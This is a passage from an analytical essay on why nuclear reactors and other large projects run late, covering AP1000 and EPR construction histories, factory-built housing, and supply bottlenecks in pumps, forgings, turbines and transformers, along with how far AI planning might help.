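| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | October 2018 | 5 years | 9.1 years |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | November 2018 | 4.5 years | 8.9 years |
| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | January 2019 | 5 years | 8.6 years |

Vogtle 3 and 4 each took a little over ten years. American rules and inexperience may explain the extra year or so, but the rest of the delay probably had causes that both countries shared, such as the unfinished design. The Chinese builders also dealt with repeated design revisions, stricter safety standards after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and reactor pumps that engineers had to redesign and retest. The same problems held up all four of these reactors at once, so they are not four independent tests.

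The Sanmen pair cost 50 billion yuan, 54 percent more than the 2008 estimate before adjusting for inflation. That is about $2,440 per kilowatt excluding financing, compared with roughly $11,000 at Vogtle. Cheap labour made the delay in China much easier to afford without shortening it much.

### The second series

In 2022 China began building the CAP1000, its own version of the AP1000. Spangler and colleagues, most of whom work at US national laboratories, compared how quickly reactors of each design reached five early milestones.

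| Milestone | First series, average days from first concrete | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 143 | 74 |
| Steam generator module in place | 314 | 197 |
| Water tank module in place | 684 | 346 |
| Reactor vessel installed | 1,249 | 547 |
| Top of the containment vessel in place | 1,641 | 797 |

The reductions average 48 percent. But the first series took another 1,564 days, on average, between the last of these milestones and grid connection, so the table covers only about the first half of the build. When the analysis was published in June 2025, no CAP1000 was finished, and its completion dates for those reactors were targets.

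The comparison also mixes several changes. The CAP1000 follows Chinese design standards, gets more than 80 percent of its content from China, and has modules altered to fit together more easily. The first series also had to adopt new safety standards during construction, after Fukushima, while the second did not. Some of the 48 percent is therefore due to the absence of bad luck, but we can't tell how much from the milestone dates.

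One related reactor, Shidao Bay 1, was already complete. It is a CAP1400, a larger Chinese design based on the AP1000, and it reached the grid 5.3 years after first concrete, compared with a planned 4.7 years. That was 1,961 days, 39 percent less than the first series' average of 3,205.

Shidao Bay 1 was also the first of its kind, so its builders could not have been reusing a finished set of drawings. Their greater speed must have come from something else, such as suppliers and engineers who had worked on the AP1000. The start of construction was also delayed after Fukushima, which may have given the designers more time to finish.

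World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026) reports that Haiyang 3, a CAP1000, finished hot functional testing on 13 August 2026, 49 months after first concrete. Vogtle 3 began those tests 97 months after its first concrete. Sanmen 3, another CAP1000 begun a few days before Haiyang 3, should reach the grid in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Containment tests completed at Sanmen 3*.

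World Nuclear News' *Haiyang 3 completes cold tests* gives the planned construction period as 56 months, which would mean opening in March 2027. That schedule looks ambitious compared with recent reactors of another Chinese design, the Hualong One.

| Hualong One reactor | Construction began | Commercial operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1 | October 2019 | January 2025 | 63 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | September 2020 | January 2026 | 64 |
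| Taipingling 1 | December 2019 | April 2026 | 76 |
| Taipingling 2 | October 2020 | August 2026 | 70 |
| Changjiang 3 | March 2021 | September 2026 | 66 |

The dates come from World Nuclear News, in *Reactor vessel installed at third Zhangzhou unit*, *First Taipingling unit enters commercial operation*, *Fuel loading under way at new Chinese units* and *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026), and from Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026). All five units took at least five years, and the later ones were not consistently faster than the earlier ones. San'ao 2, another Hualong One, had its first chain reaction on 2 December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Second San'ao unit achieves first criticality* (2026). That was 59 months after construction began, and the unit was not yet in commercial operation.

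Taipingling 1 also took 19 months to go from the end of hot testing to commercial operation. If Haiyang 3 takes as long, it will open in March 2028, after 68 months, which is still far less than the 109 months Haiyang 1 took.

### What repetition supplied, and what AI could supply in advance

The second series started with finished drawings, local suppliers, experienced crews and steady orders. AI could provide these to very different degrees.

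Drawings are the easiest to correct with software. Before anyone pours concrete, a program could simulate installing each module in the planned order and check whether the crane can reach, a welder has room to work and the pipes will arrive before their wall is closed. A thorough simulation would probably have caught many of the problems that led crews at Vogtle to ask for new drawings.

But a simulation starts from the dimensions on the drawings, and steel modules shrink and twist when people weld them, by an amount that depends partly on the factory. Engineers could learn that amount from a few trial modules, and could learn whether a pump works by running one on a test stand. So they need some physical work, but much less than building a whole reactor.

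AI could also carry lessons from one project to the next by reading every change notice and failed-test report from Sanmen, Haiyang and Vogtle and flagging each drawing that repeats an old mistake. The companies that hold those records would have to release them first. China's state-owned nuclear industry shares its records centrally, but American contractors in a billion-dollar dispute have good reason to withhold theirs.

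Crews also learn slowly from each other when their projects overlap. Work on China's first four AP1000s began within 14 months, so each crew was well into construction before it could learn much from the others, and the last reactor took only 9 percent less time than the first. Vogtle 3 started four years after Sanmen 1 and took longer. Many of Sanmen's problems were still to come when Vogtle 3 started in 2013, but this is still a discouraging example of how well builders in one country learn from those in another. An AI that updated the next crew's instructions every night could help, at least with mistakes that someone has already noticed and written down.

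Suppliers and crews are harder to provide in advance. A factory has to buy machines, make parts and pass inspections, and welders need practice. In World Nuclear News' *First concrete poured for unit 5 at Haiyang plant* (2026), the civil contractor credits its experience on the site's earlier reactors for improvements to the design and the order of work. Contractors tend to praise their own work at such milestones, but the claim is plausible.

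Reactor orders need someone with the authority to commit money. NucNet's *Cold Testing Completed For China’s Sanmen-3 CAP1000 Nuclear Plant* (2026) counted 12 CAP1000s under construction at six sites in February 2026, and Haiyang 5 followed in October. World Nuclear News' *Groundwork begins at new Chinese plant site* (2026) reports that workers are levelling a site for six CAP1400s. A supplier with that many orders can afford to buy equipment and keep its welders between jobs. AI might persuade a hesitant utility by producing a more credible estimate, but it can't sign the contract. China is also taking a risk by starting all these CAP1000s before finishing one, because a fault that appears only in operation could affect the whole series.

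Spangler and colleagues cite estimates that give some idea of how much perfect execution could lower costs without repeated builds. The costs exclude financing. They are in 2024 dollars, which is why Vogtle's is higher than the $11,000 above.

| Case | Cost per kilowatt | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, without the pandemic and the bankruptcy | $14,400 | 114–117 |
| First plant of its kind, perfectly executed | $7,000 | 96 |
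| Later plant, after the industry has learned | $4,700 | 50 |

On these figures, perfect execution of the first plant would achieve about three-quarters of the possible cost saving but less than a third of the possible time saving. The rest would come from building the same plant repeatedly. That would seriously limit how much time AI planning could save.

The 96-month estimate is probably too pessimistic for a country that already builds reactors, since Shidao Bay 1 reached the grid in 64 months as the first of its kind. The estimates are also for a similar reactor, not the AP1000, and they define perfect execution in terms of human engineers using present methods. They are still a reason not to assume that a planner who removes most of the extra cost would also remove most of the extra time.

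### Solar farms and data centres

If repetition matters this much, each project could include more of it. Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend building large things from many small, identical parts. Solar farms, which are built this way, perform best in their data.

Learning speeds up construction more when a project is made of many small parts. Suppose that every doubling of the number built cuts the time for the next one by a share r. The nth unit then takes T₁ × (1 − r)^(log₂ n), where T₁ is the time for the first. With r at 10 percent, the twelfth reactor takes 69 percent as long to build as the first, and the 2.5 millionth solar panel takes 11 percent as long to install as the first. Real learning eventually slows down, but a solar crew installs more panels in a morning than a reactor crew builds reactors in a career.

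India's Kamuthi solar farm has about 2.5 million panels and a capacity of 648 megawatts. Its owner, Adani, said in 2016 that it had built the farm in eight months. No reactor of any size is built that quickly, although the farm generates only in daylight and so produces much less electricity than a reactor of the same capacity.

AI data centres also consist largely of repeated units, racks of chips with their power and cooling. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, says that it and Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. But xAI used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time, so the 122 days leave out some of the slowest parts of an ordinary project.

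Other data centres have been late. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a developer had fallen behind schedule. The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind had stopped concrete work for about two months at a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, and that design changes had caused further delay. Even if the racks are identical, each building needs its own foundations, and bad weather can delay that work however many times the design has been built before.

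Dividing a project into modules is not enough. Vogtle used modules, but the Lake Charles factory supplied faulty ones. A factory that makes only a few enormous modules, each different, gets little of the practice that lets solar panel makers lower their costs.

### Katerra and factory-made buildings

People have been trying to make buildings in factories since at least the early twentieth century. Katerra, an American company founded in the 2010s, raised about $2 billion to do it. Brian Potter, a structural engineer who joined in 2018, describes what went wrong in an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, *How to Fix America's Building Problem (Ep. 311)*.

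Katerra hired thousands of people and built factories before it had settled on a product. It invested heavily in cross-laminated timber, thick panels of glued wood for floors and walls, and built what Potter thinks was the world's largest plant for making them. By the time the plant opened, the company had realised the panels were too expensive, and it soon wanted to get rid of the plant. Engineers repeatedly redesigned the products, but costs stayed high. The pandemic made things worse, and Katerra eventually went bankrupt. Some former colleagues told Potter that it would otherwise have survived as an ordinary business.

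Much of this was bad planning. A careful analyst could have priced the timber panels before anyone built the factory, and AI could do that sort of work cheaply. But other companies have failed with the same idea, and *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) describes obstacles that better management would not remove. A company has to divide a building into pieces small enough for a lorry, strengthen them for the journey and join them on site. Bulky pieces are expensive to move, so each factory serves only customers within about a day's drive. Americans buy around 15 million cars a year but build only about a million single-family houses, on plots that differ in shape, slope and soil.

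Solar panels and computer racks avoid most of these problems. They work almost anywhere, need little reassembly and are compact for their value, whereas a finished room is mostly empty space.

Katerra failed on cost, but factory production can still save time. Spangler and colleagues note that modules usually cost more to buy but can reduce interest costs by shortening construction. Paying more to finish sooner makes more sense for a power station financed with billions of dollars than for a block of flats.

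### Flat productivity

Productivity in construction as a whole has barely improved for decades. Potter cites a McKinsey estimate that output per hour in American construction rose by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing and 16.1 in agriculture. Government researchers found that building 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962, and a modern estimate is about 86.5.

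Modern houses are better, with more bathrooms, more insulation and stronger frames, so these comparisons understate the improvement. A study of 200 building tasks by the construction researcher Paul Goodrum found that productivity rose on average between 1976 and 1998. But Potter's own check of 40 tasks found no gain, and most of the other measures he reviews are flat or falling. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain all of them.

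This long stagnation is decent evidence that construction is hard to improve, but it doesn't show that thinking can't help. Potter notes that subcontractors often work from sparse drawings and rely on shared habits to fill the gaps. Builders avoid new methods because they need extra design and training, and a failure can put the project far over budget. AI could cheaply produce complete drawings for every plot, which would weaken one of the main reasons for keeping old methods. It would also make differences between sites less of a problem, since redesigning a house for a different slope would take minutes. However, it would not make prefabricated bathrooms any easier to transport.

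Builders also fail to use known ways to save large sums. New York's Second Avenue subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, compared with $327 million for similar tunnelling in Berlin. Potter attributes gaps like this to poor coordination, bad incentives and restrictive regulation. Better planning could help with coordination, but New York has ignored Berlin's example for years and might ignore an AI's advice too.

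New methods then have to get into the building codes. Rules allowing tall buildings made of heavy timber took more than a decade to enter the American model code, and some states still use its 2012 or 2015 edition. If an AI invented a faster way to build a wall, builders in those states might have to wait years for permission to use it.

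## Flamanville 3: lost skills and faulty welds

France kept its nuclear engineers but stopped building reactors. EDF, the state-owned utility, began building the last reactor of its old series in 1991 and poured no concrete for another until December 2007, though it operated more than fifty reactors throughout. That reactor, Flamanville 3 on the Normandy coast, was France's first EPR, a 1,650-megawatt design. EDF expected to build it in 54 months but took 220.

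### Dates, costs and the 2026 shutdown

EDF's board approved the project in May 2006 and planned to open the reactor in June 2012. It reached the grid on 21 December 2024 and full power on 14 December 2025, according to EDF's *La centrale nucléaire de Flamanville* (2026). The start-up tests ended on 26 April 2026, according to *Flamanville 3 is France’s first generation III+ EPR* by Framatome, which supplied the reactor. EDF planned to shut the plant five months later, on 26 September, for about 350 days to carry out its first full inspection and replace the lid of the reactor vessel. Poirier (2026), in *Après deux premières années chaotiques, l’EPR de Flamanville va être mis à*, puts the cost of this work at several hundred million euros. On that schedule, the reactor would restart in September 2027.

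Published costs differ because they use different prices and include different items. The later totals below come from *La filière EPR* (2025), by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes.

| Estimate | Amount | Prices of | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, May 2006 | €3.3 billion | 2005 | Construction |
| EDF, October 2019 | €12.4 billion | 2015 | Construction |
| EDF, December 2022 | €13.2 billion | 2015 | Construction |
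| EDF, November 2023 | €22.6 billion | 2023 | Construction, owner's costs and financing |
| Auditor, January 2025 | €23.7 billion | 2023 | As above, with costs EDF left out |

The auditor's total is higher than EDF's mainly because it includes about €1 billion of extra interest.

Construction appears to have cost four times the original estimate, partly because of inflation. World Nuclear News' *French auditor calls for financing guarantee for future EPR projects* reports that in 2020 the auditor put €12.4 billion at 3.3 times the original estimate. That implies that the original estimate was about €3.8 billion in 2015 prices and that the final construction cost was about 3.5 times as high.

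### A merged design and a hurried start

In 2019 EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), drew on EDF's internal documents and about 70 interviews. EDF paid for the inquiry, but Folz called the project a failure for the company.

The EPR began in 1988, when Framatome and the German firm Siemens started working together on a new reactor. By 1992 the plan was to merge France's N4 with Germany's Konvoi. The designers wanted to make a major accident ten times less likely, so they increased the number of independent safety systems from two to four, lined the containment with steel and added a structure to catch molten fuel. The EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete as an N4. Germany's regulator withdrew from the joint review in the late 1990s after a change of government,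 but the German features stayed. One set of safety valves, based on Konvoi technology, was due in 2010 but still had not passed all the French tests in 2019.

Engineers had also shrunk the buildings to save money. This made the plant harder to build because it left many concrete walls out of line and gave crews less room to install pipes and cables.

France had no immediate need for the electricity. EDF wanted to preserve the industry's skills and try out the EPR before replacing its oldest reactors. It hurried because Areva, then Framatome's parent, and Siemens had won an order for an EPR in Finland in December 2003. EDF feared that the Finnish regulator would settle the details of the design and that Areva would take its export customers.

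EDF ignored its own experience when it set the 54-month schedule. Chooz B1, the first N4, had taken 142 months just to reach fuel loading, and Civaux 2, the last, had taken 98. Folz calls the estimates unrealistic "at best". Three or four past reactors make a small reference class, but checking them would have been enough to rule out 54 months. EDF also had a competitive reason not to publish a longer figure, because the Finnish bid had offered 48 months.

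The project's managers expected 40 percent of the design work to be finished at first concrete, or 2 million of 5 million hours. By 2015 EDF expected the total to reach about 22 million hours, which would mean that only 9 percent had been finished. That figure somewhat understates the progress, because some of the later hours went on redesign that a mature design would have avoided. EDF eventually made about 4,500 design changes, and crews had to redo many installations.

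### Part-time leadership and quarrels with suppliers

Nobody managed Flamanville 3 full time until 2015. Each earlier leader had other duties, and some sat three or four levels below EDF's chairman. EDF had no schedule that it shared with its contractors and no system for forecasting the final cost. It could not fully check with its digital model whether crews could install the equipment. As at Vogtle, managers under pressure to show progress started whatever work they could, which risked disrupting the rest of the site.

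EDF signed about 150 contracts, compared with more than 500 for an N4 plant, so that it would have fewer companies to supervise. Large contractors therefore had to design whole sections and manage subcontractors, and some did not know how. Many contracts had fixed prices based on quantities that were far too low. In one, the length of piping rose by 140 percent. The companies argued over who should pay, and they had little reason to hire or invest to meet EDF's dates because no further reactors were on order.

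EDF's hardest relationship was with Areva, which was both its main partner and its rival abroad. Areva's Finnish project had started more than two years earlier, but the people building Flamanville learned little from it.

Folz reports EDF's own breakdown of the rise in contract costs from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion. Larger quantities and added work account for 35 percent of the increase, new rules for 12 percent, delay for 15 percent, and mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems for 38 percent. He warns that the split is imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, but it still suggests that changing rules contributed less to the increase than EDF's poor understanding of what it was building.

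### Excess carbon in the reactor vessel

The vessel holds the nuclear fuel under high pressure. The safety case assumes that it cannot burst, so the plant has no equipment to deal with the consequences of a rupture. The steel and its manufacture therefore have to be faultless, as Laponche and Labrousse (2026) explain in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*. They are critics of the project, but this requirement follows from the safety case itself.

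When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in the metal that solidifies last. Too much carbon makes steel less able to stop a crack from spreading, so forges normally cut away the part with the most carbon. The domes for the lid and bottom of Flamanville's reactor vessel, forged at Le Creusot in Burgundy, kept too much of that part.

A French order of December 2005 had set stricter rules for proving the quality of such parts. Manufacturers could keep using the old rules until 2011, but Areva chose to apply the new ones early. The forge made the lid's dome in 2006, before Areva and the safety regulator had agreed how to test it. Full tests would have destroyed the dome, which weighed over 100 tonnes. It took the two sides until 2011 to agree to cut samples from a similar dome instead.

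Meanwhile, another factory kept machining and equipping the lid. In November 2010 Areva found faults in 80 percent of the welds around the fittings that pass through the lid, and the repairs lasted until 2015. The tests revealed the excess carbon at the end of 2014, when the vessel was already in the reactor building.

Engineers then ran about 1,700 tests and measurements on three sacrificial domes. In October 2017 the regulator accepted the vessel, but it allowed the lid to be used only until 2024 unless EDF could show how to inspect it fully in place. EDF ordered a replacement, which arrived in June 2026.

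The excess carbon was an information problem, since people had to cut up steel to find it, but they could have done so eight years earlier. A good planner would have cut up a test dome before anyone machined the real one, especially since, according to Laponche and Labrousse, the regulator had warned EDF in 2005 about serious quality problems at the forge. AI might have helped Areva design a convincing test in less than five years, though the regulator would still have had to accept it.

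The carbon problem was expensive, but it may not have delayed the opening. The regulator ruled on it a year before EDF then planned to load fuel, and by that time the welds on the steam pipes had become the bigger problem.

### Eight welds in the containment wall

The steam pipes run from the reactor building towards the turbine. In its safety report, EDF also treated a break in these pipes as ruled out. This principle, called break preclusion, reduces the need for protection against a broken pipe, but the welds must meet an unusually high standard.

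Contractors made the welds between 2013 and 2016, and the shortfall in quality became public in early 2017. Crews could repair about fifty of them fairly easily, but eight more were much harder because they lay where the pipes pass through the containment wall. EDF first tried to prove that these eight were strong enough without repair, then offered to repair them after the reactor had started. The regulator rejected both options, the second in June 2019.

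In October 2019 EDF postponed fuel loading from late 2019 to the end of 2022 and added €1.5 billion to the cost. World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry* attributes this to repairing the welds in the containment wall. Framatome reports that the repairs to the steam circuit ran from August 2020 to May 2023. Retesting the plant took until spring 2024, so the eight welds delayed it by at least three years.

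How much AI could have helped depends on why the welds were bad. Folz found that in some cases contractors passed incomplete specifications to their subcontractors and checked the work poorly. If that happened here, software that compared the welding instructions with the safety report could have caught the mismatch before welding began. But Folz also cites these welds as evidence of incompetent firms and a shortage of qualified welders, and better instructions would not have given welders the practice they lacked. In either case, a thorough check of the first few welds in 2013 would have saved years.

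Three and a half years also passed between the discovery and the first repairs. Faster engineering could have shortened that period, and so could an earlier decision by EDF to stop arguing and make the repairs.

### Many engineers, few experienced builders

The 22 million hours of engineering amount to roughly 14,000 years of full-time work, but Flamanville lacked people who had recently built a reactor. Many specialists had retired, and others had not used their skills for years. Folz found lost skills at every level: EDF had forgotten how to run a large construction site, its design offices issued specifications that nobody could meet, and factories with too little nuclear work had lost their expertise. The 2020 audit criticised a failure to recognise how much technical competence the industry had lost.

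Several of the early delays show different skills failing.

| Problem | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked foundation slab, then missing steel ties | 2007–08 | about 3 months |
| Impossible flatness requirements, then bad welds on pipes through the containment lining | 2008–09 | about 11 months |
| Fatal accident, then new rules for crews working side by side | 2011 | 4–5 months |
| Faulty welds on the brackets supporting the main crane | 2012 | over 12 months |

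These delays add up to at least 30 months if they did not overlap. The flatness requirements were a planning failure, since a competent designer would have known that builders could not meet them. The drawings showed the ties, but workers left them out.

The crane brackets are harder to classify. The welders did poor work and the inspectors passed it. EDF then had another company make brackets that were easier to weld. So better design can make up for some lack of skill, and AI could look for such changes throughout a plant before construction. AI could also take over inspectors' paperwork, which Folz thought distracted them from watching the manual work.

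Flamanville is strong evidence against the claim that late projects had ample talent. As at Vogtle, AI could plausibly replace much of the lost experience in scheduling, design and supervision, but not the welders' practice. Folz does not estimate how much of the delay each of these two shortages caused.

### Taishan and Olkiluoto

China built two EPRs at Taishan in half the time.

| Reactor | First concrete | Commercial operation | Planned months | Actual months |
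|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | October 2005 | April 2023 | 48 | 210 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | April 2026 | 54 | 220 |
| Taishan 1, China | October 2009 | December 2018 | 52 | 110 |
| Taishan 2, China | April 2010 | September 2019 | 52 | 113 |

Folz gives several reasons for Taishan's lead. China had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years, so it had plenty of qualified welders. The project's leaders worked on site from start to finish, with many of the engineers nearby. The site had ample space, and when a part for the first reactor failed, crews could borrow one from the second. Taishan also started later and avoided some early French and Finnish mistakes, so practised crews explain only part of its lead.

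The two reactors cost about 95 billion yuan, or €12.35 billion at the 2019 exchange rate, roughly what EDF then expected to spend on one reactor. Folz puts the overrun at 60 percent of a 60 billion yuan budget, which includes a 20 percent allowance. Against the basic budget of 50 billion, the overrun was 90 percent.

Even with experienced crews and stable management, Taishan 1 overran its schedule by 58 months, about a third of Flamanville's 166-month overrun. Operating this first reactor also revealed a problem that years of design work had missed. Some of its fuel rods were damaged, and it shut down for a year from July 2021. The Cour des comptes reports that a design fault at the bottom of the vessel may be partly responsible for the damage. EDF plans to put reinforced fuel into Flamanville as a precaution, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power*.

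Areva and Siemens sold Olkiluoto 3 to the Finnish utility TVO as a complete plant. Their costs rose from an estimated €2.3 billion in 2003 to €9.6 billion in 2023, in each year's prices and excluding financing, and the project helped to break up Areva. Areva had budgeted €10 million for testing and start-up and now expects to spend about €1.3 billion. Olkiluoto was also late, under a different owner and regulator, so EDF's management cannot fully explain Flamanville's delays.

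### The EPR2

EDF plans to build six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, and has done far more engineering in advance than it did for Flamanville 3. At Flamanville, it had done about 2 million hours of design before pouring the first concrete. For the EPR2, it had spent 10.5 million hours on engineering and management by the end of 2023 and budgeted another 4.2 million for 2024.

But more hours did not guarantee a finished design. In 2023 a review committee assessed six buildings for the move to detailed design and held back the three that make up the nuclear part of the plant, which did not pass until July 2024. In its cost estimate of late 2023, EDF moved the first concrete pour from the end of 2027 to September 2028, and the first reactor's opening from 2036 to 2038. In 2025 the Cour des comptes advised EDF to withhold its final investment decision until financing was secure and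 the detailed design was on schedule.

The estimated construction cost had already risen from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion, in 2020 prices. EDF later raised it to €72.8 billion, 41 percent above the €51.7 billion estimate, before it started building any of the reactors. An increase at this stage is better than one discovered on site, because EDF can still change the design or cancel.

*EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) reported in October that the latest review had found the programme on track and that EDF expected to make the investment decision by the end of the year. The EPR2 design will almost certainly be more complete at first concrete than Flamanville's was, but how much more depends on the next two years of work.

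The regulator, now called ASNR, has also reviewed the design of the main reactor components early enough that manufacturers could begin production knowing its requirements. That should keep them from spending years making another lid before anyone agrees how to test it.

Passing on lessons and skills remains difficult. EDF owns 30 percent of Taishan but had trouble getting information about the faults there, and confidentiality clauses still restrict what the owners of different EPRs can share. The Cour des comptes also cites a projection that the French nuclear industry, which employs about 200,000 people, will need another 100,000 recruits by 2033.

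## Reactor pumps, heavy forgings and gas turbines: parts few factories can make

Even builders with finished drawings and enough skilled welders have to wait for parts. They must order some components, called long-lead items, months or years ahead. The risk of delay is greatest when only one company makes the part, as with the most advanced chip-printing machines. If that company's product fails, every project that depends on it can stall at the same point.

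### The AP1000's coolant pumps

Each AP1000 has four coolant pumps, which drive water through the reactor. Each pump is almost seven metres tall and weighs about 91 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 pump passes qualification tests*. Westinghouse ordered the first 16, for Sanmen and Haiyang, from the American company Curtiss-Wright in 2007. Curtiss-Wright had supplied more than 1,400 pumps with sealed motors since the late 1950s, and it expected to deliver the first four AP1000 pumps in late 2011.

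The maker of such a part has to qualify it, which means proving through tests and inspections that it meets the specification. The first pump passed in 2012 after 50 cycles and more than 500 hours of operation. But in May 2013 Curtiss-Wright told the NRC that a piece of an impeller blade had broken off during a pump's final test. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 pumps China-bound again* gives a casting flaw as the most likely cause. The company resumed shipping pumps to China that autumn. Atomic Insights' *Reactor Coolant Pumps for AP1000 still a problem* reports that by April 2014 some of the pumps in China had failed tests after installation and another round of redesign and testing was under way.

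Curtiss-Wright (2015) announced in October that the lead pump had passed its final tests. This time it had run for more than 1,600 hours and started and stopped more than 600 times, according to Vietnam Energy's *AP1000® RCP reaches full qualification*. The first two pumps for Sanmen 1 were due to leave the factory by the end of the year, four years late. Seven other reactors in China and the United States were waiting for pumps.

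Sanmen 1 opened almost five years late, and the pumps could account for up to four of those years. The original schedule had the plant opening nearly two years after the first pumps arrived. It opened nearly three years after the end of 2015. These dates are consistent with the pumps being on the critical path for most of the delay, but they don't prove it, because design revisions and new safety standards also delayed the plant in those years. A Chinese official blamed the pumps for only some of the delay, according to Fox Business' *Design problems delay nuclear plants in China*.

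The delay was largely due to missing information, since a very experienced manufacturer did not learn of the faults until it ran the pumps. Better planning could have exposed them sooner. Running the first pump for 1,600 hours instead of 500 would have added less than seven weeks of continuous operation and might have revealed a weakness before any pumps went to China.

Better engineering might also have shortened the redesign. Even 1,600 hours is only 67 days, so most of the last 18 months or more went on other work, such as design, manufacture, inspection and regulatory review. But engineers have to retest such a pump after almost any change, so each failed redesign would have taken months, however quickly they thought of it.

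Westinghouse could have paid a second company to develop a pump as insurance. But Curtiss-Wright took eight years from the 2007 contract to produce a pump that passed the longer test, so a second supplier hired after the broken blade in 2013 would probably have been too late for Sanmen.

### Forgings for reactor vessels

A forge makes the parts of a reactor vessel by pressing hot steel ingots into rings and domes. The largest reactors need a press that exerts about 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes of force and accepts ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes, according to World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*. Such a press typically makes the parts for about four vessels a year, alongside other work.

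In the late 2000s Japan Steel Works claimed about 80 percent of the world market for large nuclear forgings but could supply enough for only four reactors a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear component orders bolster JSW results*. In 2009 no other company could make the lid of the AP1000 reactor's vessel or three parts of its steam generators. The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) cites a World Nuclear Association forecast that the world might build as many as 237 reactors by 2030, or more than ten a year.

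Reactor companies rushed to secure forgings. Areva arranged supplies until at least 2016 and bought 1.3 percent of Japan Steel Works, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works to triple capacity*. American companies ordered forgings before any customer had committed to buying the reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders*.

Japan Steel Works began expanding in 2008 and had a second 14,000-tonne press working in early 2010. World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain* puts the cost of the expansion at about 80 billion yen ($850 million). The company expected to be able to supply about 12 reactors a year once it finished in 2011. So an experienced forge needed about two years to add a press and expected to need about three to triple its output.

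A newcomer needs longer to learn the work. Atomic Insights' *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* quotes an estimate that the British company Sheffield Forgemasters could enter the market for large vessels in three years if it had a big enough press. It also lists Doosan in South Korea and Mitsubishi in Japan as able to make large forgings, and OMZ as Russia's supplier. American forges mostly make aerospace parts, and Whitton's *Start the Presses* points out that skill with one metal does not necessarily carry over to another. Even an established nuclear forge can get the steel wrong, as Le Creusot did with Flamanville's vessel.

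Whitton cites an estimate that by 2021 the world's forges could make about 42 reactor vessels a year, far more than the number of reactors countries now start. The shortage eased because several companies invested and because most of the expected American orders never came.

### Gas turbines and transformers in 2026

Gas turbines are scarce now. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract and that by the end of the year it expected to be mostly sold out through 2030. It had just raised its output from about 12 gigawatts a year to 20, and it plans to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts and waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The energy writer Mark Jaffe, who compares all three manufacturers, puts Mitsubishi's backlog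 of large turbines at 35 gigawatts (Jaffe 2026).

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it enters and leaves the grid, are also scarce. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation recorded waits of more than 120 weeks in 2024. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. Both sets of figures appear in CFi.CN's *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

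According to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a data centre building takes about two years to construct. If the developer orders a power transformer on the day construction starts, the finished building stands idle for about six months before the transformer arrives.

The transformer shortage may get worse. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University forecast that supply could fall well behind American demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. More factories will need more of the special steel used in transformer cores, which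 has only one producer in the United States.

### Why waits lengthen as a factory fills up

Suppose a factory makes large castings one at a time, and each takes a month on average. If orders arrive at random and production times vary widely, the average time from order to delivery is W = S / (1 − u), where S is the average production time (here, one month) and u is the share of capacity in use.

| Capacity in use | Average time from order to delivery |
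|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months |
| 80% | 5 months |
| 90% | 10 months |
| 95% | 20 months |

Orders sometimes arrive in bunches, and the factory needs spare capacity to catch up. At 50 percent use, it has about 15 spare days a month. At 95 percent, it has a day and a half, so new orders often wait while it finishes the previous bunch. Steadier orders and production would shorten these waits, but waits would still rise sharply near full capacity.

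Once orders exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. If the factory can make 12 castings a year but receives 15 orders, the wait gets three months longer every year. Something like this has happened with gas turbines. At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would need almost six years to deliver the 116 gigawatts it had under contract. Its planned expansion would let it finish about a year sooner, in early 2031.

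Buying early helps the buyer but doesn't make the factory faster. If five customers are each waiting for one casting from a factory that makes one a month, and the fifth pays to go first, it gets its casting four months sooner and the other four each wait a month longer. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed a contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. The early order was sensible for Chevron, but it pushed later buyers back.

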